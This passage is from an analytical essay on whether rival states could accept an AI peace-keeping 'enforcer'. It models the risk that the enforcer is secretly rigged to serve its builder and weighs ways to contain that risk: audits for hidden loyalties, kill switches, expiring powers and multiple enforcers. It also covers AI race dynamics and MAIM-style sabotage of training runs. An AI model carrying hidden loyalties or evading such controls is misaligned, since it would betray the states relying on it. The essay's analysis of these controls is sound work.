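Suppose B has 1,000 missiles and believes it can deter A as long as 200 would reach their targets. The enforcer receives 100 interceptors at each of ten steps, and each interceptor can stop one missile. After eight steps, 200 missiles would still get through. After the ninth, only 100 would, too few to deter A if the enforcer turns out to serve A.

A and B could add interceptors ten at a time, but eventually one batch would still take B below 200. If B's ability to deter faded gradually instead, there might never be a batch worth fighting over, which by Fearon's reasoning about territory makes war less likely. But B could also accept one tolerable step after another until it could no longer object.

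The ninth step also changes what A can gain by cheating. Until then cheating was worth 10, but a rigged enforcer that B cannot resist might be worth 100. The two remaining steps are worth 6 to A, so the trade that followed would have to be worth 94 to keep A honest. Even that would not work, because A could use the enforcer to make B go on trading and so would get the value of that trade either way.

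B might also panic at this point even if A is honest. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The weeks before the ninth step would be such a crisis, and everyone would know the date in advance.

Software causes a further problem that Baruch did not have. A country that dismantles a hundred bombs has a hundred fewer, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on this when it said that the transfer of plants would take years and could follow a timetable. Knowledge was different even then, since nobody can take it back once it is out, and a trained AI is closer to knowledge than to a plant. If A puts one copy of its best military AI under joint control and keeps another, it has given up nothing. Dividing the enforcer's mandate into parts would not divide its abilities either, because a machine that can police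 one border can probably police them all as soon as somebody sends it the weapons.

So B could safely accept only steps that involve things that exist in limited numbers, such as interceptors, chips and data centres, and that stop while B can still hit back. In the example, the two sides could agree to stop at 800 interceptors and never take the ninth step. The enforcer could then keep the peace among most of the world's states, but A and B could still defy it, though C could not.

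## Limiting the harm a rigged enforcer could do

An enforcer limited to 800 interceptors is less useful to state B than one that could stop every missile, but far less dangerous to B if state A has rigged it. More generally, when outsiders can't make the builder trustworthy, they can try to reduce what they would lose if it cheats.

Under the acceptance condition, a country can tolerate a higher chance of rigging if a rigged enforcer could do less harm. In the earlier example, the country would gain 10 from a fair enforcer and end up at −10 if it refused. If it would lose 990 under a rigged enforcer, it could tolerate only a 2% chance of rigging. If it would lose 90, it could tolerate 20%, and would need to be about 94.6% sure of each of the four beliefs instead of 99.5%.

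Limiting the loss would also make imperfect audits more useful. Suppose the country starts with a 30% suspicion and an audit finds nothing. With a loss of 990, suspicion would have to fall to 2%, so the audit would have to catch about 95% of hidden loyalties. With a loss of 90, suspicion would have to fall only to about 20%, so catching 42% would be enough. The best AuditBench tool managed that, though not on the best-hidden behaviours.

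But a weaker enforcer usually keeps the peace less well. If the limits cut the country's gain from 10 to 5, its threshold falls from 20% to about 16%. A country would be better off with the strong enforcer if it put the chance of rigging below about 0.55%, but few rivals would put it that low.

### A narrow mandate

Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself over a rival's airspace. A rule like this, based on location, is probably easier to agree on and harder to fool than a rule about who attacked first. An attacker can still broadcast false satellite signals, but there is less to fake.

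The enforcer could apply a rule such as "no armoured unit may enter this 50-kilometre strip along the border". Anyone with satellite pictures could check its rulings, so the rival that didn't build it might notice favouritism within weeks.

Writing a narrow rule into the specification does not change V_B, however, because a rigged enforcer may ignore its specification, so the limit has to be in the weapons. If the enforcer has only short-range interceptors along the border and nothing that can hit a city, the most it can do to help A is let A's tanks through and stop B's. Patell and Guest add that defensive weapons need not be perfect to reassure a rival. It would help if a defence with them would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail.

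The drawback is that the enforcer would miss anything that doesn't cross a line on a map. A could still hack B's power grid, cut off its trade or pay for a coup. The young woman who wants to leave C would get no help. States would also have more reason to use whatever methods the enforcer could not stop.

### Switches and weapons in outsiders' hands

Outsiders could keep some way to defend themselves or shut the enforcer down. In the Intelsat plan, the founders' leaders hold kill switches. A broader version could gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few places and let every member state, founder or not, shut the chips down.

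This would help B because a rigged enforcer could do less harm to a country that can hit back, and because A would have less reason to rig it. If B could still punish A after the enforcer was running, the repeated-game test would apply as it does to trade deals, and a high enough chance of detection would again deter A from cheating.

Off switches can also leave the rules unenforced. Suppose nine governments each hold one, and each has a 2% chance a year of using it by mistake or out of spite. At least one would do so about every six years. Requiring two governments to act together would cut the risk to 1.3% a year, but a government that was the only one to detect rigging could no longer stop the enforcer. Patell and Guest suggest that automatic penalties could lock assets for a fixed time instead of destroying them. A switch that suspended the enforcer for thirty days would similarly limit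 the harm from mistakes.

A government planning an attack would use its off switch first, so anyone with a switch could escape the rules. Limiting each switch to its holder's own territory would let B protect itself from a rigged enforcer without exposing A to attack. But C's elders could also use their switch to keep people from leaving.

A and B could keep enough missiles to destroy each other as a safeguard against a rigged enforcer, but they would also keep some risk of the war that the enforcer was meant to prevent. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over fifty years and 63% over a century.

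### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives a detailed plan for rivals to hold power over each other without an enforcer. The plan is a deal between the United States and China called Plan A (no relation to state A), which the project recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, from 2030 to 2040.

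Under the terms Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and developers publish how they train their models so that everyone can see what the others are doing. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments can declare and inspect. The first monitoring hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

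Both countries would keep building data centres during the delay, so they could race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes two ways to arrange it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips could require a code from the rival country and stop working if it didn't arrive. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, within each other's reach. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo wants both countries to end up roughly where they were before the deal, without missile strikes on data centres.

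State B would find this easier to accept than an enforcer, because it would only have to believe that it could see what A was doing and stop it, not that A's machine was loyal to the rules. But the plan postpones the question of who should control a superintelligent machine, and its authors don't expect it to be adopted or to be safe if it is. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, or about 6% a year. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

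### Would anyone press the button?

The threat may not be believable. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson starts from the project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would run about five times faster with ten times the computing power. In the scenario, computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the data centres, the world could be in more danger than if it had never made the deal.

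Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Davidson points out that in Plan A the same fear would protect a country that cheated. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, so China might prefer to do nothing. China would also end up relatively weaker, because each country keeps its older chips in safe storage and most of those are American. By Davidson's figures, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To keep each other from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

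Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might be "too chicken" to act if the danger seemed modest, but thinks they would if they expected to be conquered. He wants pressing the button to hurt whoever presses it, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let AI improve slowly through software, which would leave less computing power to race with. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

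State B would also be unsure whether it would dare to use any switch or weapon it kept. Suppose using it would cut B's loss from 990 to 90. If B were certain to act, it could tolerate a 20% risk. With only an even chance of acting, its expected loss is 540 and it can tolerate a risk of about 3.6%. With a 90% chance, it could tolerate about 10.5%.

Davidson suggests that AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres after a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but the systems would effectively be rule enforcers themselves, so each country would want to know who had built them.

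In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China agrees. Countries usually sign treaties partly to avoid bargaining like this over every dispute. The critic also notes that experts may never agree on whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also press the button to gain an advantage. One of the scenario's authors replied that the arrangement would still significantly improve on the status quo, and invited the critic to propose a better one.

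Friedman thinks exposed data centres could encourage an early strike, because a government that expected to lose its machines would be tempted to use them or attack first. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some missiles would survive a surprise attack. He also argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms Beijing would find most attractive, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

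### Powers that run out

If a chip stops unless it receives a fresh code, nobody has to dare to press an off button. The regular vote on renewing the enforcer's powers could work the same way if the powers lapsed by default and the expiry date were built into the hardware, so that the enforcer could not ignore a refusal to renew them.

How much a renewable term helps depends on its length. Suppose a country would lose 99 a year under a rigged enforcer, which adds up to 990 if the enforcer lasts forever and δ is 0.9. Suppose too that the country would recognise the rigging before the term ended, refuse to renew and return to its present position. A fair enforcer would always be renewed, so the gain from it stays at 10, and the value of refusing is still −10.

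| Length of term | Loss if the enforcer is rigged | Tolerable chance of rigging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99 | 18% |
| 5 years | 405 | 4.8% |
| 20 years | 870 | 2.3% |
| No expiry | 990 | 2% |

Only a very short term for the enforcer would do much to limit the harm, and governments would find it hard to live under one. Each government whose consent was needed for renewal could demand something in return every year, and a state that wanted to attack its neighbour would know when the neighbour's protection might lapse.

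The table is also optimistic. A rigged enforcer might do lasting damage within a year, for instance by letting A take a province that it could still hold after the enforcer expired. Renewal could also become a formality. Kokotajlo expects each year of Plan A to give the countries more reason to keep it, because a breakdown would set their economies back further. Countries that had let their armies run down under an enforcer would be in a similar position, and might renew it even if they strongly suspected it of favouring A.

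### Several enforcers that must agree

Outsiders might also refuse to depend on a single enforcer. Suppose A, B and a middle power each build one, and the weapons need codes from more than one of them to fire. If each enforcer has an independent 20% chance of being rigged by its builder, there is a 49% chance that at least one is rigged.

If all three machines must agree, a rigged one can't attack anyone by itself, but it can block action against its builder. That leaves a nearly even chance that at least one builder could break the rules freely. If two out of three are enough, A's machine can't protect A by itself, and A can use the weapons against B only if the middle power's machine also agrees. B would therefore worry less about A's honesty and more about whether the middle power is friendly with A.

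Davidson describes a version of this problem in Plan A. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's. The United States could then no longer destroy them all by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, but China might race ahead with Europe instead.

The machines might also wrongly agree without any plot between their builders. If developers trained them on similar data by similar methods, all three could misjudge a hard case in the same way. Or they might fail to agree when they should. If A's enforcer concludes that B fired first and B's concludes the opposite, the weapons stay locked while the war goes on. If each machine instead has its own weapons, it may fight for its builder, continuing the old rivalry with faster weapons.

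C has no machine in this scheme. A reader commenting on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the governments and companies carrying out such a plan would always do better to keep the parts that protect them from one another and drop those that protect everyone else. By that reasoning, A, B and the middle power might easily agree on a definition of coercion that let them close C's schools.

The arrangement also requires the enforcers to be roughly equal in strength. If A's machine could defeat the other two, or break the locks on the weapons, the other two machines' refusal would not stop it. A would therefore have to let its rivals finish enforcers about as strong as its own, and might have to help them.

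## How missing assurance leads rivals to build their own

If state A refuses to help its rivals finish enforcers, state B can still try to build one. B would probably prefer not to, because a second enforcer would be expensive and might escape B's control. But B might build one anyway if it thought letting A have the only enforcer would be worse.

### A game of holding back

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build an enforcer alone or wait for a design that both can check. The numbers below are invented and show what a state gains or loses compared with today.

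| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −90 |
| Build | 5 | −10 |

A state that builds alone gains less than it would from a shared design, because it pays for the whole project and runs the risks of a machine nobody else has checked. If both build, the arms race leaves each worse off. A state that holds back while the other builds loses 90, as it did under the rigged enforcer in earlier examples.

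Let p be the chance that the other state builds. Holding back is then worth 10 − 100p on average and building is worth 5 − 15p, so a state should hold back only if p is at most 1/17, or about 6%. So State B would build even if it were 90% sure that A was holding back.

Two rival states can each end up building their own AI even if neither wants to dominate the other. Suppose each sees a 4% chance that the other has secretly started building, which is low enough to tolerate. A must also consider that B has the same doubt about A and might build out of fear. If A puts the chance of that at 3%, the total risk is about 6.9%, which is more than A will tolerate, so A builds. B can follow A's reasoning, which gives B more reason to build.

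The loss of 90 assumes that the other state's enforcer is certain to be rigged. If the chance of rigging is r and a fair enforcer is worth 10, being left behind is worth 10 − 100r on average. The table shows how this changes the decision.

| Chance that the other's enforcer is rigged | Value of being left behind | Highest tolerable chance that the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −90 | 6% |
| 60% | −50 | 11% |
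| 40% | −30 | 20% |
| 20% | −10 | Any |

At 20%, B would do as well under A's enforcer as in an arms race, so fear of A gives it no reason to build its own. The better B's evidence about A's enforcer, therefore, the less evidence it needs about A's plans.

### A trust dilemma

With the original payoffs, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, so both restraint and racing are stable. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Raising the payoff for building alone from 5 to 15 would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Inspections could not then stop a state from building, because it would build even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma.

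Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw a superintelligence project nearing completion would have good reason to attack it. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win the race. In the last case, the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety.

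The same assumptions make an accident more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in ability, which would leave engineers very little time to learn how to control the new system. Even if a country avoided both war and an accident, it would have given a few of its people a machine stronger than its army. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that, so even the winner might do better under mutual restraint.

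They give an example of how a country could nonetheless choose to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds its own. It would hold back if inspections could bring the 20% below 10%, so the inspections would not have to be perfect.

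How good they must be depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A state should then hold back unless it is more than 89% sure that the other is racing, compared with 6% in the game above. Being left behind is only slightly worse than a race in their example because they think a race is nearly ruinous anyway. State B might see a much bigger difference, since being left behind could mean perhaps centuries under A's rigged enforcer.

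Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see and which look different from ordinary commercial computing. They add in a footnote that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, could change this, which is the same problem as with the 1,160 chips.

Money could also turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI that might become an enforcer can run factories and write software before then. If holding back cost each state 6 in lost growth, mutual restraint would be worth only 4, less than the 5 from building alone. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes such earnings into account, along with each state's beliefs about the technology's costs and when it will arrive. A promise not to build an enforcer would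 be easier to keep if it left a state free to profit from less powerful AI.

### What a race does to safety

A race could also make the winning machine more dangerous, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

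A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because capability then decides most races and a team gains little by reducing safety.

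Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge does harm in this model because teams can use it to work out when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that discovers it is weak knows it will probably lose if it is careful. If every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and it takes the greatest risks when the gap is small. But when μ and e are both low, two teams that know both teams' strength can be safer than two that know only their own.

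This gives A and B a reason to be careful about what inspectors report. News that B is only six months behind could make A rush. News that B's machine would treat A fairly would reduce e, and therefore the risk of disaster. Inspectors could follow the example of the warhead detectors and report only whether each side is keeping to the rules, not how much progress it has made.

However, every team in the model is racing, so an inspector could never report the most useful finding, that a rival has stopped.

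### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose C, which may be much more than 1. σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, and when it is low, the better-placed state nearly always wins.

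Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. According to the model's formulas, if C is below about 1.6, each state races even if its rival has paused. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too, which is a trust dilemma. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 5.9, which makes a pause easier to reach and to keep.

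An uneven race can turn out differently. Suppose C is 2 and the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it is likely to win anyway and would rather not risk a disaster. The laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. If A were the frontrunner and paused to make its enforcer safe, B might race during the pause.

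Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. This evidence shows concern more than willingness to stop. The American government and critics of regulation still cite the danger of falling behind, according to Rendall and colleagues, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

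This kind of restraint also depends on the technology staying dangerous. If engineers learned to make powerful AI reliably obedient, B would be less afraid of losing control and have one less reason to hold back. A's main way to deter B from racing would then be to reduce W by convincing B that it would be treated fairly if A won.

### Attacking the other project

A state too far behind to win a race could try to stop the leader instead, for the reasons in Powell's model of shifting power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it is finished.

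Their ladder of escalation begins with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly, which is hard to trace because training runs often go wrong by themselves. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They argue that building underground would not protect a state, since it would take three to five times as long and leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

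Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already exists and that governments need only recognise and maintain it. They recommend agreeing on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, putting data centres far from cities, and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. State B could therefore use the threat to obtain the assurance that State A would not offer freely.

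The threat works only if B can tell what A is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model trained cheaply. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report, or in one of a dozen laboratories they were not watching closely. A spy sent to watch a project can also steal from it, so spying adds to the tension.

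False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that A is making a secret bid, and B's spies would notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. About 73% of alarms would be false. If A knew that B might act on an alarm, A would have a reason to strike first, and B would know that.

Other critics doubt that states would go so far. Burdette and Demelash, in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what pushes states towards such a war and are among the more sceptical about its likelihood. Rendall and his co-authors, who cite them, give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme anyway. A government also seems unlikely to risk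 nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. But they add that a government might take that risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at speed.

A nuclear-armed state might also have less to fear from being left behind than the game assumes. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missile launchers even against superintelligence. If B believed that, its loss might be closer to 30 than 90, and it could tolerate a 20% chance that A was building.

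Such doubts don't make preventive attack a useful tool. An enforcer would remove B's power to strike back, so B would probably want to stop it more than any other project, and A could not disguise it as a chatbot service for long. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening each other's laboratories. Two RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), take resilience further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever its adversaries do with AI, and not to stake its safety on winning the race or slowing it.

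### Washington and Beijing

It is not clear that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and conduct do not clearly show that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. Some of them stand to gain from this story, since technology companies can use it to argue against regulation. The United States has also been inconsistent, letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

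There is some evidence on the other side. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced plans to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Although this is a company's plan and not the government's, an American official might reasonably put the chance of a secret Chinese programme above 6%. If the United States raced in response, China would have a much stronger reason to race too.

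The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

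A channel for discussing incidents could prevent some false alarms. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, American officials could explain before anyone treated it as sabotage. But China would be relying on their word, and they would give the same explanation for an attack they wanted to hide. The channel would therefore help two governments that already want to hold back, but it would do less to show either one that the other wants to.

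Scientists from the two countries could also work together on AI safety. Rendall and his co-authors recommend this, and suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on the subject. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the electronic locks on nuclear weapons because it did not want a Soviet accident. Likewise, neither country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Joint research would give scientists from both countries a reason to meet, and later inspectors would need that sort of contact, though the research would not show B that A's machine was fair.

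### Satellite navigation

No government has had to choose between living under a foreign rule-enforcing AI and building its own, but governments have faced a similar choice about satellite navigation. The United States developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and also broadcast a signal for civilians. From 1990 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres and enemies could not use them to aim weapons. Airlines and shipping companies around the world came to depend on a service that the American military could make worse at any time.

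On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ordered an end to the degradation, and overnight civilian receivers became accurate to within about 20 metres. This was a real concession, but a later president could have reversed it with a single order. Clinton also said the United States had shown it could deny the signal in particular regions if its security required it. In September 2007 the Defense Department announced that its next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the degrading feature. That was a foreclosure guarantee, at least for the new satellites, the first of which launched in December 2018.

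Europe still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The European Commission proposed it in February 1999, and European governments approved its development in March 2002, nearly two years after Clinton's order. The first test satellite was in orbit by the end of 2005, so Europe had already committed itself when the American guarantee came. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, under civilian control.

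Washington worried that Galileo's signals would overlap with those of the American military, so that it could not jam Galileo in wartime without disrupting its own signals. In 2004 the United States and Europe agreed on signals that avoided the problem. Europe was willing to let the United States keep the ability to jam Galileo on a battlefield, but not to depend on the United States for satellite navigation.

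China approved its BeiDou programme in 1994 and launched the first two satellites in 2000. A retired Chinese colonel told the *South China Morning Post* in 2009 that the army had lost track of two missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1996, and that officers blamed American interference with GPS. No independent evidence has confirmed this, and China had approved BeiDou two years before the exercises. China also agreed in 2003 to invest in Galileo, but the partnership soured as Europe kept control of the secure signal and the main decisions. BeiDou covered Asia and the Pacific by the end of 2012 and the whole world by 2020.

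Europe and China had economic motives as well as distrust. The Commission expected Galileo to bring jobs and a share of the growing receiver market, and China wanted a space industry. If business had been the main reason for Galileo, private investors should have wanted to pay for it. It was planned as a partnership with industry, but negotiations with a group of companies collapsed in 2007, partly because it was hard to see how anyone would earn much by competing with a free American signal. European governments then agreed to pay for the satellites with public money. This suggests that they valued independence for its own sake, though governments also subsidise projects for jobs and prestige.

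China's motives are easier to judge. The United States encrypts its best GPS signals for its own forces and its allies, so China could never have used them. No promise about the civilian signal would have satisfied an army that might one day fight the United States. Europe might conceivably have accepted the 2007 guarantee if the United States had offered it in 1998 along with a share of control, but a similar offer would probably not have changed China's mind.

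The case for building was also unusually strong because a second navigation system hurts nobody. Most new phones are more accurate because they combine signals from several systems. In the game above, the payoff when both sides build would be positive, and a country could build without caring whether its rival did. Small countries, which could never have afforded satellites, gained a free spare system. A second enforcer, by contrast, would endanger the first, and C might face two sets of rules about its schools with nobody to decide which applied.

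### National models

Governments are now making similar decisions about AI. Early in 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred officials from using DeepSeek's models on government devices because they were worried about data security. The Netherlands had already started work on a public language model, GPT-NL, partly to avoid depending on foreign companies. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete to build what it called a sovereign AI model. China has a more direct reason to develop its own chips, because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones since 2022 and can change the restrictions at any time.

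One way to tell whether a government is building its own AI out of distrust or as industrial policy is to ask what it would accept instead. A country that feared only that a foreign supplier might cut it off or read its data could download an open model, often for free, and run it on its own computers. A country that feared hidden bias would also need to know how the model was made, because downloading a model doesn't remove its bias. Switzerland's public universities released a model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods, so that anyone can examine how they made it. A country that wanted a domestic industry would not be satisfied with either kind of model.

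By this test, South Korea's programme looks mostly industrial, since it measures its teams against the world's leading models. The bans on DeepSeek are mostly about distrust, and cause little disruption because officials have plenty of other chatbots to use. GPT-NL seems to be a mixture of the two. None of these governments has come close to going to war over a chatbot, and they have little reason to, because a citizen who dislikes one model can switch to another.

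An enforcer's builder could not offer outsiders either remedy in full. A could publish the training data, as the Swiss did, but this would help B catch up. B could not run a private copy of the enforcer on its own terms, because a machine that keeps the peace between states has to hold power over all of them at once.
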